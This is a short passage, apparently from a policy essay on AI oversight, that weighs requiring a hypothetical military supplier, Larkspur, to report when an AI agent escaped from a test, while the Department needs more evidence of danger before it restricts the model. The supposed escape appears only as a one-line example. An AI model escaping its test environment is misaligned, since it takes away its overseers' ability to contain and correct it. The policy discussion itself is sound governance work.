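The same separation would suit a military supplier, though with a much lower threshold for action. Larkspur could be required to report that an agent had escaped from a test, but the Department would need further evidence of danger before it restricted the model or penalized the company. The Department would hear about the escape early, and Larkspur would have less reason to stop running the test.
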